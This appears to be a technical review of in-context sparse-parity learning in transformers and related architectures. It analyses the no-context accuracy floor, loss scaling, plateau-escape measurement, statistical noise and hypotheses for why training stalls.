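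A model that ignores the examples can score higher when some rules are withheld from training, as in the experiments of Abedsoltan and colleagues. If a model trains only on {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, it can score 75% on those pairs by always answering with the majority vote of their three labels. A researcher who expected only 55.5% from a model that ignores the examples could mistake this for in-context learning. The same majority vote scores only 25% on the withheld pair {1, 4}, because the label for {1, 4} is the product of the other three labels, which differs from their majority whenever the three aren't all the same.

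If training includes 44 of the 45 pairs, the best no-context predictor stays the same, because the smallest winning margin in the ten-bit table is 24 to 21 and removing one pair never changes the winner. The predictor therefore scores 55.5% on the missing pair too. A model trained on nearly all the pairs could ignore its examples and still score slightly above chance on withheld pairs. Abedsoltan and colleagues' transformers also scored slightly above chance on withheld pairs without the running products.

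Biased input bits also raise the floor. The best answer to each query stays the same, because the pair is still drawn uniformly and independently of the query, but the bias changes how often the informative queries come up. If each bit is +1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, queries with few −1s become more common and the floor rises from 55.5% to 56.6%. It reaches 68.9% at a probability of 0.8 and 82.1% at 0.9. Always answering +1 is nearly as accurate at those two probabilities, at 68% and 82%.

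Researchers might also want biased inputs because they can make parities much easier to learn. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, trained small two-layer networks on a fixed parity of five bits out of 128. Training failed completely with uniform bits, but the same kind of network found a perfect solution when each bit was 1 with probability 0.6. They attribute the difference to correlations between single bits and the label, which are zero for uniform inputs. In their biased task, the average product of a relevant bit and the label is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, compared with 0.000064 for an irrelevant bit.

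The same bias would provide a much stronger clue in an in-context task with two relevant bits, where a relevant bit's average product with the label is 0.2 and an irrelevant bit's is 0.008. The examples in a prompt could then reveal the hidden positions one at a time, which is impossible with uniform inputs. But the bias would also make it easier to score well without the examples, so an experimenter would have to recalculate the floor before interpreting any improvement in accuracy.

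### Why the gain hardly shows in the loss

Training minimises cross-entropy loss, which depends on the predictor's confidence as well as its label. If a share q of the pairs gives +1 on a query, the best output without context is z = log(q/(1 − q)), whose sign is still the majority vote. On a query with five −1s, 20 of the 45 pairs give +1, so the best output is log(20/25), or about −0.22, which predicts −1 with very low confidence.

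With the best output for every query, the expected loss for two bits out of ten is as follows, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms):

| −1s in the query | Share of queries (%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 or 9 | 2.0 | 0.500 |
| 2 or 8 | 8.8 | 0.651 |
| 3, 4, 6 or 7 | 64.5 | 0.691 |
| 5 | 24.6 | 0.687 |

The weighted average loss is 0.681. A model that always outputs z = 0 has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, so the best predictor that uses only the query lowers the loss by only 0.012, or 1.7%. This improvement would be barely visible on a loss chart whose vertical axis runs from 0 to 0.7, but on an accuracy chart it would be a rise from 50% to 55.5%.

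The two measures differ so much because accuracy grows in proportion to the lean |a(x)|, while the loss falls roughly in proportion to its square. A query with three −1s has a lean of 1/15, which raises accuracy by 3.3 percentage points but reduces the loss by only about 0.002. Since the average of a(x)² is 1/45, the total reduction in loss should be close to 1/90, or 0.011. The few very lopsided queries, for which the square is a poor approximation, account for the small remainder.

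Overconfidence can cancel this reduction. Suppose a model gives the majority answer to every query but always outputs z = +1 or z = −1. Its accuracy is 55.5%, the best possible without examples, but its expected loss is 0.759, which is worse than that of a model that always gives both answers equal probability. This matters when researchers use a no-context loss to rescale training curves. Kim and colleagues divide each task's loss by the loss of its optimal no-context function, so that plateaus should appear at a height of 1. For parity, they define that function by its accuracy, with outputs of +1 and −1. Using those outputs directly as z would make the divisor 0.759 instead of 0.681, and a model with the lowest possible no-context loss would appear at a height of 0.90.

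## How are the height and length of a plateau measured?

A plateau's height is a loss or an accuracy, and its length is a number of training steps. Both depend on choices that a training curve doesn't show, such as which prompt positions are included in the average and how far the loss must fall before the plateau counts as over.

### The training runs

Kim and colleagues use a small version of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. It has 12 layers with 8 attention heads each and uses vectors of 256 numbers, so the layers have about 9.4 million weights in total. An input has d values but a label has only one, so they pad each label with d − 1 zeros. A trainable linear map turns inputs and padded labels into 256-number vectors, and another turns the model's final vector into the single output z. Each prompt has 120 input-label pairs, or 240 vectors.

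Training starts from random weights. Each step draws 64 new prompts and updates the weights with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.0001. The inputs have 10 or 15 values. If several tasks train together, they share the 64 prompts equally. Over a million steps, a parity task trained alone gets 64 million prompts, while each task in a six-way mixture gets about 11 million. Comparing escape times in steps therefore understates how much less of its own data a task needs when it trains in a mixture.

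The training loss averages over all 120 positions, including the early guesses, while the test accuracy uses only the last query. For pairs among ten bits, information theory gives the lowest possible loss. The labels in a prompt can reveal at most which of the 45 pairs is hidden, which is log 45, or about 3.8 nats, of information. An ideal predictor's losses therefore add up to about 3.8 nats over the whole prompt, an average of 0.032 per position. The best no-context predictor has a loss of 0.681 at every position, or about 82 in total.

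### A common scale for the loss

Raw losses differ widely between tasks. With ten inputs and weights centred on zero, the best no-context predictor has an average squared error of 12 on Kim and colleagues' quadratic regression, 10 on linear regression and 3 on sparse linear regression, and a cross-entropy of 0.681 on parity. If Kim and colleagues added these raw losses together, regression would dominate the training. Dividing each loss by its no-context value puts every plateau near 1 and gives the tasks similar weight.

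When a model trains on one task, the divisor hardly affects training. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so a constant factor in the loss almost cancels out. The divisor still affects the measured end of a plateau, because the rule for finding it uses the scaled loss.

For parity, the published formula leaves the divisor unclear, because its no-context answers are only +1 or −1 and cross-entropy needs a probability for each answer. If +1 and −1 mean complete certainty, every wrong answer has an infinite loss and the formula breaks down. The code that Garg and colleagues released, whose general set-up Kim and colleagues follow, converts the output z to a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With +1 and −1 as z, that function gives the inflated divisor of 0.759 mentioned earlier. The choice also changes how far the loss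 has to fall to reach a scaled value of 0.8, the threshold for the end of a plateau. The calculated values for two bits out of ten are:

| No-context output used for the divisor | Divisor (nats) | Height of the lowest no-context loss | Loss at a scaled value of 0.8 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probability for each query | 0.681 | 1.00 | 0.545 |
| Always z = 0 | 0.693 | 0.98 | 0.555 |
| Majority answer as z = +1 or −1 | 0.759 | 0.90 | 0.607 |

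The published formula doesn't determine which of these divisors the parity runs used. In a mixture, the largest one would also give parity about 10% less weight than intended.

Scaled losses from different research groups may not be comparable either. Garg and colleagues' code also divides the loss by a baseline, but the baseline is the average error of the least-squares solution. A value of 1 in their logs therefore means that the model has matched the best method for linear regression, whereas in Kim and colleagues' plots it means that the model has learned nothing from the examples.

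### When is the plateau over?

Kim and colleagues define the escape time as the first step after step 100 at which the scaled training loss, averaged over the latest 100 steps, is below 0.8. Parity training is complete when the test accuracy, averaged over the same window, exceeds 95%. Regression training is complete when the average test error falls below 0.2. In a mixture, each task has its own escape and completion times.

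The averaging adds a small delay, which hardly matters when plateaus last thousands of steps. If a model went from the floor to perfect performance in a single step, the rule would register its escape 21 steps later and its completion 89 steps later.

The threshold of 0.8 matters more, because it is well below the plateau. A well-calibrated model that is equally confident in every answer would need to be right about 76% of the time to cross it (or about 70% with the largest divisor in the table). A model could therefore make considerable use of its examples and still count as stalled. Suppose it uses the nearest-neighbour method, with the right confidence for each degree of similarity. By the end of the prompt it would be right 78% of the time, but its average loss over all positions would be 0.563 nats. Dividing that by 0.681 gives 0.83, so the model would count as never having escaped,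 whereas dividing it by 0.759 gives 0.74, which would count as an escape.

This would be a serious problem if models often settled at such intermediate solutions. Kim and colleagues report a single plateau followed by rapid learning, and in that case any reasonable threshold gives nearly the same escape time. But when they trained parities over pairs together with one other task, completion came on average about 10,000 steps after escape, a delay that escape time alone doesn't measure.

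A stricter threshold would be practical. Each batch contains 7,680 predictions, and the standard error of their average loss is only 0.0016 nats for a model at the floor. Averaging over 100 steps reduces this to 0.00016, so random variation between batches would almost never cause a false escape, even with a threshold of 0.99. The looser rule protects better against temporary dips and imperfect scaling, but it can miss the first signs that a model is using its examples.

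### How many prompts does it take to see the floor?

Accuracy on the last query is noisy because each prompt gives only one right or wrong answer. When accuracy is near 50%, its standard error over n prompts is about 50/√n percentage points. For one batch of 64 prompts, that is 6.25 points, which is larger than the gap between guessing and the floor for pairs among ten bits. For 100 batches, it is 0.6 points. If a six-way mixture leaves only about 11 parity prompts per batch, the standard error over 100 batches is 1.5 points.

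Suppose a researcher wants the floor to be three standard errors above 50%. The calculated numbers of prompts are:

| Task | Floor minus 50% (points) | Prompts, last query only | Prompts, all 120 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | 5.5 | 750 | 7 |
| (15, 2) | 3.5 | 1,850 | 16 |
| (10, 3) | 2.9 | 2,600 | 22 |
| (15, 3) | 1.5 | 9,400 | 79 |

The values in the last column are much smaller because all 120 predictions can contribute to the estimate while a model isn't using its examples. Scoring only the last prediction makes sense for a model that has learned the task, but on the plateau it discards more than 99% of the useful data.

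The training loss is also more informative than it looks on a chart. The gap of 0.012 nats between the best no-context predictor and a model that always outputs z = 0 is about seven standard errors for a single batch. However, the loss is hard to interpret because overconfidence can hide the gap.

With 1,280 test prompts and a standard error of 1.4 points, Bhattamishra and colleagues could distinguish the floor from guessing for two bits out of ten, but not for three. They also write that the standard deviation of every value in their table is "within 0.5". Half a percentage point would be too small for the variation between evaluations on fresh prompts when accuracy is near 50%. The 0.5 could instead be a limit on the standard deviation of single answers, which can't exceed 0.5 when right answers count as 1 and wrong ones as 0. The table's results for parities of any size on 20 bits give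 an idea of the noise, since all nine methods should score about 50% and they range from 47.8% to 51.1%.

Tuning adds another source of error. Bhattamishra and colleagues tried models of different depths and widths and several learning rates to find the best performer. If ten equally good models are each scored on 1,280 prompts, the highest score will overstate that model's accuracy by about two percentage points on average. Their transformer's 53.7% on pairs could be partly due to this effect if they used the same test results to pick the model and to report its accuracy. Evaluating the chosen model again on new prompts would remove the bias.

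*Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* also uses 1,280 test prompts, but it describes averaging over all positions. With 139 positions per prompt, the standard error would be about 0.12 points. This evaluation could easily show that a transformer was at 55.5% rather than 50%, if someone compared the result with the floor.

### Is the model using its examples?

Even a very precise accuracy of 55.5% doesn't show how a model reached it. A model that solved 11% of prompts perfectly from their examples and guessed on the rest would have almost the same accuracy as the best no-context predictor. Three other measurements can tell them apart. These are the expected results for pairs among ten bits, in percent or percentage points:

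| Measurement | Always answers −1 | Best no-context predictor | Perfect learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the last query | 50 | 55.5 | 100 |
| Agreement with the majority vote of the 45 pairs | 65.6 | 100 | 55.5 |
| Rise in accuracy from first to last position | 0 | 0 | 44.5 |
| Answers that change when the example labels come from another pair | 0 | 0 | 50 |

For parity, Kim and colleagues report agreement with the majority vote. During training, they record how often the sign of the model's output differs from the best no-context answer to the same query. This comparison doesn't use the true label, so it removes the noise from the hidden pair. The model that solves 11% of prompts and guesses on the rest would agree with the majority vote only about 51% of the time, so a single batch would be enough to rule it out.

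High agreement is strong evidence, but low agreement is harder to interpret. On queries with three or seven −1s, the vote is only 24 to 21. A model that gave the opposite answer on all of these queries would agree with the vote on 77% of all queries and still be 53.9% accurate. Small errors in the output can therefore reduce agreement a lot but accuracy only a little. For three bits out of ten, agreement is also a poor measure unless the researcher leaves out ties, because the 120 rules divide evenly on the 25% of queries with five −1s.

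Another useful measurement is accuracy by the number of examples seen. A no-context predictor's curve is flat, but a model that has begun to use its examples does better later in the prompt, even if its overall accuracy has barely moved. With 1,280 prompts, the difference between the average accuracies of the first and last 60 positions has a standard error of about 0.26 points, so a rise of one point would be clear. Bhattamishra and colleagues published such curves for all their tasks. Garg and colleagues' code also records the error at each position during training, so researchers who build on it can draw the curve without further measurements. Kim and colleagues' test accuracy covers only the last position, so it can't show such a rise.

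The third measurement is an intervention in which the experimenter keeps the inputs and the query but chooses a different hidden pair and recomputes the labels of the examples. A no-context predictor's output stays the same, while a perfect learner changes its answer on half of the queries. Repeating this for all 45 pairs would show how much the examples affect the answer to a single query.

The new labels should come from another rule in the same class. Random labels, or the original labels with every sign reversed, would almost certainly fit none of the 45 pairs, so a trained model's response might reveal little about its normal behaviour. The choice matters even more in mixtures of tasks. Kim and colleagues propose that a stalled model uses the examples to recognise the task, such as parity or linear regression, but not to find the specific rule. If so, swapping one parity for another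 would leave the output unchanged, while swapping parity labels for regression labels would change it.

A change in the output doesn't by itself show that the model has learned something useful, since attention can carry irrelevant details of the labels to the query. The researcher should also check whether the output moves towards the correct answer for the new pair. Kim and colleagues don't report this test, and it seems nobody has published it for transformers stalled on sparse parity. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained models with noisy labels, but that tests robustness, not whether a stalled model uses its labels.

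### Runs that never escape

Kim and colleagues' main table lists the escape times of single-task parity runs that never left the plateau as "> 1000k", meaning more than a million steps. Another table in the same paper lists single-task parity as "∞". The first entry is safer, because a run still on the plateau after a million steps might have left it later. Statisticians call such an observation censored, as when a medical trial ends while some patients are still well.

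Censored runs make the mean misleading. In an invented example, five runs differ only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the prompts. Four escape after 4,000, 6,000, 9,000 and 30,000 steps, and the fifth is still on the plateau when training stops at a million. The mean of the first four is about 12,000 steps, but it leaves out the most important result, which is that one run didn't escape. Counting that run as a million steps raises the mean to about 210,000, which is only a lower limit. The median is 9,000 whatever happens to the fifth run. If more than half of the runs are still on the plateau when training stops, the median is unknown too, and the fraction that have escaped by a given step is a better summary.

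When only a few seeds are run and all of them stall, that is good evidence that escape is unreliable, but it can't establish that escape is impossible. If three runs all fail to escape within a million steps, the chance of escaping in that time could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. Ten failures out of ten would reduce this limit to 26%.

The number of steps a model takes to leave the plateau can vary a lot for the same task. In Kim and colleagues' main table, a model trained only on linear regression leaves after 9,000 steps on average. Their table on uneven mixtures lists 2,800 steps for linear regression alone, and for another experiment they saved a model as it left the plateau at 19,000 steps. Settings that the tables don't list may explain part of this sevenfold range, but a range that wide is a reason to publish the time of every run.

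Each entry in the main table is an average over all the mixtures of a given size that include the task, so it combines variation between partner tasks with variation between seeds. For parity over pairs trained with two of the five other tasks, there are ten such mixtures. (The caption describes this entry as an average over all 20 sets of three tasks, but half of those don't include the task.) A high average could mean that one partner task helps very little or that one run had an unlucky seed. Running several seeds for each mixture and reporting them separately would distinguish the two.

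Censoring also affects comparisons between escape times. Kim and colleagues measure how much training on one task first helps with another by dividing the new escape time by the escape time from scratch. For sparse parity, the escape time from scratch is only known to exceed a million steps. If a model escaped after 10,000 steps, its ratio would be below 0.01, but could be much smaller.

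## Do trained models behave like the best predictor that ignores the examples?

At least some trained models do. Kim and colleagues report that the stalled model has an accuracy of around 0.55 on pairs among ten bits, and that its answers closely match the majority vote of the 45 pairs. The match is stronger evidence than the accuracy alone.

In the plots, disagreement with the vote is close to zero during the plateau, both for a model trained on pairs alone and for models trained on pairs together with linear or quadratic regression. This agreement is hard to reach because most of the votes are nearly tied and knowing the winner barely lowers the loss. A model whose loss appears stalled has therefore learned some very faint regularities.

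It is a little unclear how close the match is, because the text gives no number for it. The main caption describes the measure as a squared distance for every task, which can't be right for parity if the model is well calibrated. The no-context answers are +1 and −1, but the best outputs on most queries are only about 0.13 or 0.22 in size, so their average squared distance from the answers would be at least 0.6 even if every sign were correct. The appendix defines the measure for Boolean tasks as the share of wrong signs, which fits a curve near zero much better.

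It is also unclear which architecture produced the 0.55. The sentence with this number cites a chart of Mamba and Hyena (a network that uses long convolutions instead of attention), but the chart's caption mentions only loss. In the same paper, both models leave the plateau on pairs without help from other tasks, Mamba after about 7,500 steps and Hyena after about 1,100, while transformers are still on it after a million. The 0.55 could therefore describe a short phase in Mamba and Hyena, the long stall in transformers, or both. The captions of the agreement plots don't name an architecture either. Transformers are the most likely source because they are the paper's main model, but accuracies listed by architecture would be better evidence.

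### Recognising the class but not the rule

In regression with weights centred on zero, the best no-context predictor always answers zero, and even an untrained model can come close to that. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing the weights from a normal distribution with a non-zero mean μ. The best no-context answer to linear regression is then μ times the sum of the query's values.

With ten inputs and μ = 1, a model that always answers zero has an average squared error of 20, compared with 10 for the best no-context predictor. The always-zero model's average squared distance from that predictor's answers is also 10, so a distance near zero means that a trained model has learned the average rule. Kim and colleagues report distances near zero for linear regression trained alongside parity, and for quadratic regression with μ = −1.

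For mixtures of tasks, Kim and colleagues make the stronger claim that a stalled model uses the examples to identify the function class, then gives the best no-context answer for that class. The best evidence for this is a mixture of linear regression with μ = −0.5 and quadratic regression with μ = 0.5. Both tasks draw their inputs from the same distribution, so the query alone doesn't reveal the class. A model that ignored the examples would have to compromise between the two no-context answers. By calculation, its squared distance would be about 2 from the linear answer and 3 from the quadratic one, and its scaled loss would level off at about 1.2 instead of 1. Kim and colleagues found that the output closely matched the correct no-context answer for each class, so the model must have used the examples.

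Recognising the class in this mixture is much easier than finding the rule. The quadratic labels average about 1.6 and the linear ones average zero, so a model could classify most prompts correctly by averaging the labels, without relating any label to its input.

The parity mixtures don't support the same conclusion, because the query alone reveals the class. Parity inputs contain only +1s and −1s, while the other task in the plots of these mixtures is linear or quadratic regression, whose inputs are normally distributed numbers. A model that ignored every example could therefore produce the same curves. These experiments show that the model keeps separate no-context answers for the two classes, but not that a model stalled on parity gets any information from its examples.

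Mixing pairs with conjunctions would be a better test, because both classes can use the same random bits. In Bhattamishra and colleagues' recipe for conjunctions, each bit appears in the rule, plain or negated, with probability 0.3. If the mixture used this recipe, a random conjunction would be false on a given ten-bit query about 80% of the time. On almost every query, this would outweigh the parities' tendency towards one answer. A model that couldn't tell the classes apart would therefore nearly always answer "false" and score about 50% on the parity prompts, while a model that could would score 55.5%. Kim and colleagues already train this mixture, so the test would only require recording the parity accuracy during its plateau.

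### Earlier scores near 50%

Bhattamishra and colleagues tested five architectures on parities of two bits out of ten and concluded that none did better than chance. The five were the transformer, Hyena, an LSTM (an older recurrent network), DSS (a state-space model, from the same family as Mamba) and RetNet (a hybrid of recurrence and attention). They trained on parities for 500,000 steps and reported one score per architecture, over 1,280 prompts. The last two columns compare each score with guessing and with the accuracy floor.

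| Model | Accuracy (%) | Standard errors above 50% | Standard errors below 55.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 53.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Hyena | 52.0 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| LSTM | 51.1 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| DSS | 49.7 | −0.2 | 4.2 |
| RetNet | 48.7 | −0.9 | 4.9 |

The transformer's score is compatible with the 55.5% floor and hard to explain by guessing alone. The other four models average 50.4%, which is about seven standard errors below the floor if their test prompts were independent. "Chance-level" therefore seems a fair description of these four as a group, but probably not of the transformer.

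The low scores in the table make it unlikely that tuning explains the transformer's result. If Bhattamishra and colleagues had tried ten RetNet settings that were all guessing, and had picked the best one on the same prompts they used for the final score, the chance of its scoring 48.7% or less would have been about one in 35 million. They therefore probably picked the RetNet setting on separate prompts. Presumably they did the same for the transformer, so its 53.7% is probably not the highest of many scores obtained by guessing.

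A score between 50% and 55.5% could also come from a model that has learned the vote imperfectly. The best no-context outputs are so small that slight noise changes many of their signs. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each output would lower accuracy from 55.5% to 54.0% but raise the loss by only 0.005 nats. With a standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy would be 52.6%, close to Hyena's score, but the loss would be higher than that of a model that always outputs zero. Training should remove noise that large, although a badly chosen learning rate might prevent this.

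A single accuracy figure can't confirm any of these explanations, or rule out that the transformer solved a few prompts from their examples. Bhattamishra and colleagues report that average gradients were very close to zero after a few training iterations. This doesn't help much, because gradients would be small both for a model that always outputs zero and for one that has learned the vote.

The scores may also depend more on the training set-up than on the architecture. Hyena ended at 52.0% in these experiments, while Kim and colleagues' Hyena mastered the same task in about 1,300 steps. The two set-ups differ in how they encode bits and positions, among other things, and neither paper explains the gap. So RetNet's 48.7% is weak evidence about RetNets in general. Another run with a different seed might have ended at the floor or solved the task.

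### Other plateaus at predictable levels

Researchers have also found networks stuck at calculable accuracy levels in other tasks. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) studies small transformers that must multiply a sequence of elements from a mathematical group without writing out intermediate steps. In one group with 60 elements, the models learned to place the running product in the right set of four elements with at least 99.9% accuracy. They did no better than chance at picking the product from within that set, so their accuracy on the product itself was 24.9% to 25.1%. This is stronger evidence than a final accuracy that matches the predicted level, because the paper also measures how often the models find the right set.

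The same work found that runs of the same task can get stuck at different accuracy levels. In the group of all 120 orderings of five objects, some runs learned whether the product was an even or odd permutation, which halves the number of candidates. Those runs had accuracy near 1/60, and the others were near 1/120. The agreement with 1/60 is partly a result of the definition, since a run counted as having learned this property only if its accuracy was close to that value. Still, the split is a reason to examine stalled parity runs individually, because an average of 53% could mean that every run is slightly below the floor, or that half the runs are guessing and the other half have learned the vote.

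Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, designed a fixed task with a plateau of known height. They trained a small feedforward network on 32 related problems. In each problem, the label is 0 if two hidden parities are both 1, and 1 otherwise. One parity is a single bit used only by that problem, and the other is a three-bit parity shared by eight problems.

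A network that has learned only the first parity can predict the label with certainty whenever that parity is 0. The other half of the time, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the loss is one bit. The average loss is therefore half a bit, compared with 0.81 bits for a network that has learned neither parity. On the problem that Minniti and colleagues highlight, the network learned the private bit by step 750, and its loss then stayed near half a bit until it learned the shared parity at around step 12,000. This is a single run, and they caution that the loss levels alone don't identify the network's internal representation.

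Accuracy would not have revealed this plateau. A network that knows neither parity can always answer 1 and be right 75% of the time, and knowing one parity doesn't improve on that. For in-context parity, a partial solution visibly improves accuracy but barely improves loss. The measure that reveals a partial solution depends on the task, so it is safer to record both.

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) studies a task closer to in-context parity. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. Each sequence came from a new random chain, so the model had to estimate those probabilities from the sequence itself. During training, they measured how far the model's predictions were from those of several known strategies. The model first gave every state the same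 probability. It then predicted each state according to how often it had appeared in the sequence so far, and finally switched abruptly to the correct method, which uses how often each state has followed the current one.

In the first stage, the model ignores the context completely. The middle stage differs from the parity plateau because counting states uses the context. It is more like recognising the function class, since the model extracts something useful from the prompt but not enough to solve the task. Comparing a model with several strategies also shows when one replaces another, which makes it more informative than measuring the model's distance from just one strategy, as Kim and colleagues do.

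### Is there a 50% stage first?

A randomly initialised model should agree with the majority vote no more often than chance, so its accuracy should start near 50% and reach 55.5% later. It is unclear whether accuracy stays near 50% long enough to count as a separate stage, and nobody seems to have reported such a stage for in-context parity.

Work on other tasks suggests that this is plausible. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that networks first learn the best answer that ignores the input, which for squared error is the average label. They proved this for deep linear networks with bias terms (trainable constants added to the inputs of a layer), and observed it in image classifiers and in people who learned a category task over three days. Parity labels are balanced, so the best constant output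 is z = 0, with an accuracy of 50%. A network whose initial outputs are small is already close to this solution, so it has almost nothing to learn in this first stage.

The majority vote is also not an especially simple function of the query. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) measured networks' sensitivity during training, meaning the probability that flipping one random input bit changes the answer. Transformers and LSTMs started with insensitive functions and gradually learned more sensitive ones. A constant answer has a sensitivity of 0, while the majority vote of the 45 pairs has a calculated sensitivity of 0.33, higher than the 0.20 of a single pair's parity. If the same tendency holds for in-context training, models should learn to give a constant answer before they learn the vote.

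In the Markov-chain experiments with two states, a predictor that uses only the current state can do better than one that assigns equal probabilities. Being in a state is evidence that the chain spends much of its time there, and the calculated probability that the next state will be the same is 59%. This predictor corresponds to the one that scores 55.5% on parity, and assigning equal probabilities corresponds to guessing. Edelman and colleagues report a stage at which models assign equal probabilities, but no 59% stage. Their models may have passed through it briefly, or skipped it because counting states was more useful.

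For parity, the loss would barely show such a transition. On Kim and colleagues' scale, which divides the loss by that of the best no-context predictor, a model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.02 and the best no-context predictor has a loss of 1.00. Two successive stages with these losses would look like the single plateau that Kim and colleagues describe.

Accuracy could also change well before the loss does. If a model's outputs have the right signs but only a tenth of the best size, its accuracy is 55.5%, while its loss has fallen by only about a fifth of the possible 0.012 nats. The stage at 50% accuracy could therefore be very short, provided the noise in the outputs is smaller than these weak signals.

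Kim and colleagues' disagreement curves should contain part of the answer, because a model's disagreement with the vote would fall from about 50% to nearly zero when it learns the vote. Kim and colleagues don't report when this happens. Scoring every prediction in a training batch would be enough to date it, since the gap between 50% and 55.5% is almost ten standard errors for a sample of that size. The same scores would show whether Bhattamishra and colleagues' four weaker models stalled before learning the vote, or learned it and then lost it.

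## Why does training stall at this level?

A transformer stalled at 55.5% makes full use of the query but does not use 119 examples that could bring its accuracy close to 100%. The evidence strongly suggests that suitable weights exist and training fails to find them, rather than that the transformer cannot use the examples on this task. It is less clear why the weights are so hard to find. One explanation is that the examples provide almost no training signal until several parts of the solution work together. Another is that attention takes a long time to settle on the right positions.

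### Can a transformer do this task at all?

The main evidence that transformers are incapable of the task comes from *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, where transformers with up to 24 layers and vectors of up to 768 numbers all failed on parities of two bits out of ten. A Mamba with two layers solved the task easily. If the transformers had been too small, the bigger ones should have done better, so their failure at every size suggests that they lack the ability.

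But the task doesn't need much computation. The following method uses nothing beyond similarities and sums:

1. For each example, count the positions where its input matches the query and subtract the number of positions where they differ. Call the result m.
2. Multiply the example's label by m² − 10.
3. Add up these numbers over all examples and answer with the sign of the total.

The method works because (m² − 10)/2 is a sum over all 45 pairs, in which each pair contributes its product on the example times its product on the query. The total is therefore a weighted sum of the pairs' products on the query, where each pair's weight is the number of examples whose label matches its product minus the number whose label doesn't. With 119 examples, the hidden pair has a weight of 119, while the weights of the wrong pairs scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 11. The method's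 calculated accuracy is about 95%. Two attention layers could approximate the method. The first would copy each input to the position of its label, and the second would score each input's similarity to the query, using several heads together to approximate the square.

Training can also find a solution. Kim and colleagues used a transformer with the same depth and width as one of the transformers that failed in the Mamba comparison, but theirs learned the task within a few thousand steps when it trained on other tasks at the same time.

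*Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* cites older work on transformers and parity as agreeing with its result, but that work concerns a different problem, in which each bit of a long string has its own position and the answer is the parity of the whole string. Even on that problem, transformers may fail for some reason other than being unable to represent parity. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven theories with the performance of trained models. Theories that limit each attention head to one position rule out parity, but a theory that lets heads average over positions does not. In the experiments, small transformers failed to fit even their training data on parity, which Altabaa and colleagues take as a sign that the obstacle is optimisation, not a limit on what a transformer can represent.

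A fixed training budget can also make a model look less capable than it is. In *Sometimes less is more*, a GPT-style model trained on 2,400 examples of a fixed parity of size 18 reached 99.3% training accuracy but 53.7% test accuracy, so it had mostly memorised the examples. With 80,000 examples and the same budget, its training accuracy was 50.6%.

### What does the Mamba block supply?

The Mamba comparison still helps show what is difficult for transformers. It also included a transformer with a single Mamba block at the start, which learned parity almost as efficiently as a pure Mamba, measured by the median number of steps over five random seeds with a limit of 500,000. Another hybrid began with attention and used Mamba blocks in place of feed-forward networks. It learned much more slowly, although it contained more Mamba blocks. These results suggest that a Mamba block is most useful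 before the first attention layer.

Mamba reads the prompt in order, but this recurrence alone doesn't explain why it learns parity. The LSTM that Bhattamishra and colleagues trained is also recurrent, and it did no better than guessing. Mamba also doesn't need its best-known feature, the ability to choose what to remember depending on the input, because a variant without it, S4-Mamba, learned parity about as well. The researchers suspect that the important parts are convolution and gating, which S4-Mamba also has.

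In the standard design, each Mamba block begins with a short convolution, a learned weighted sum over the current position and the three before it. This immediately combines each label with its input, which is one position earlier. An untrained attention head, by contrast, spreads its weight roughly evenly over every position it can attend to. At the end of a 240-vector prompt, each position gets about 0.4% of the weight, compared with 25% if a convolution divides its weight equally over four positions.

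Gating multiplies the result by numbers computed from the current position. At a label's position, this can give the product of the label and each input bit, which is useful because the task depends on products. An ordinary transformer has to compute such products in its feed-forward networks, after attention has brought the label and the input together.

This explanation also fits Mamba's results on a fixed parity task in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, where three of 16 bits determine each output. Mamba did worse than a transformer on this task and made no real progress, so it is not good at parity in general. Each bit in that task has its own position, and the relevant bits can be well beyond the reach of a short convolution. In the in-context task, all ten bits of an input share one position, and the label comes right after them.

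The hybrid experiment doesn't prove that the convolution is responsible, because the transformer with an initial Mamba block also gained gating and lost the usual positional encoding (the added signal that marks each vector's position in the sequence). Adding only a convolution to an otherwise unchanged transformer would be a cleaner test.

### Why half a solution doesn't help

To benefit from the examples, a transformer that solves the task by elimination has to do four things:

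1. Join each input to its label, which is in the next position.
2. Form the products of candidate pairs of bits in that input.
3. Compare these products with the labels across examples, to find the pair that always matches.
4. Apply that pair to the query.

The majority vote requires none of these steps. A feed-forward network can count the −1s at the query's own position, without any attention.

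A partial solution does little to predict the query's label. Take one example, with input x and label y, and a query q. For any pair of positions, multiply y by the two bits of x and the two bits of q at those positions. If the chosen pair is the hidden one, the product always equals the query's label. Otherwise, it matches the query's label half the time. Averaged over all possible hidden pairs, the correlation between the product and the query's label is 1/45. Leaving any of the five numbers out of the product makes the correlation exactly zero.

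The query alone provides much simpler clues. The product of any two of its bits also has a correlation of 1/45 with the label, and the majority vote combines these 45 products. Training can therefore improve on guessing by using products of two numbers from a single position, but any further improvement needs products of five numbers from three positions. This is probably the best available explanation of why training stalls at 55.5%.

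Using one example also improves accuracy very little. A predictor that made perfect use of the query and one example would be right 57.2% of the time, compared with 55.5% for the query alone. The large gains come from combining many examples, which requires the same mechanism to work for all of them.

A simple model shows how this could produce a long plateau and a sudden drop. Suppose the effect of the examples on the output is the product of four strengths, one for each step, and that all four start at the same small value. Under plain gradient descent, each strength grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other three. Three quarters of the total time passes before the strengths double, and halving the starting strength makes the total time four times as long. Unlike in this model, the parts of a real network don't start out equal, and training can strengthen one of them for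 an unrelated reason.

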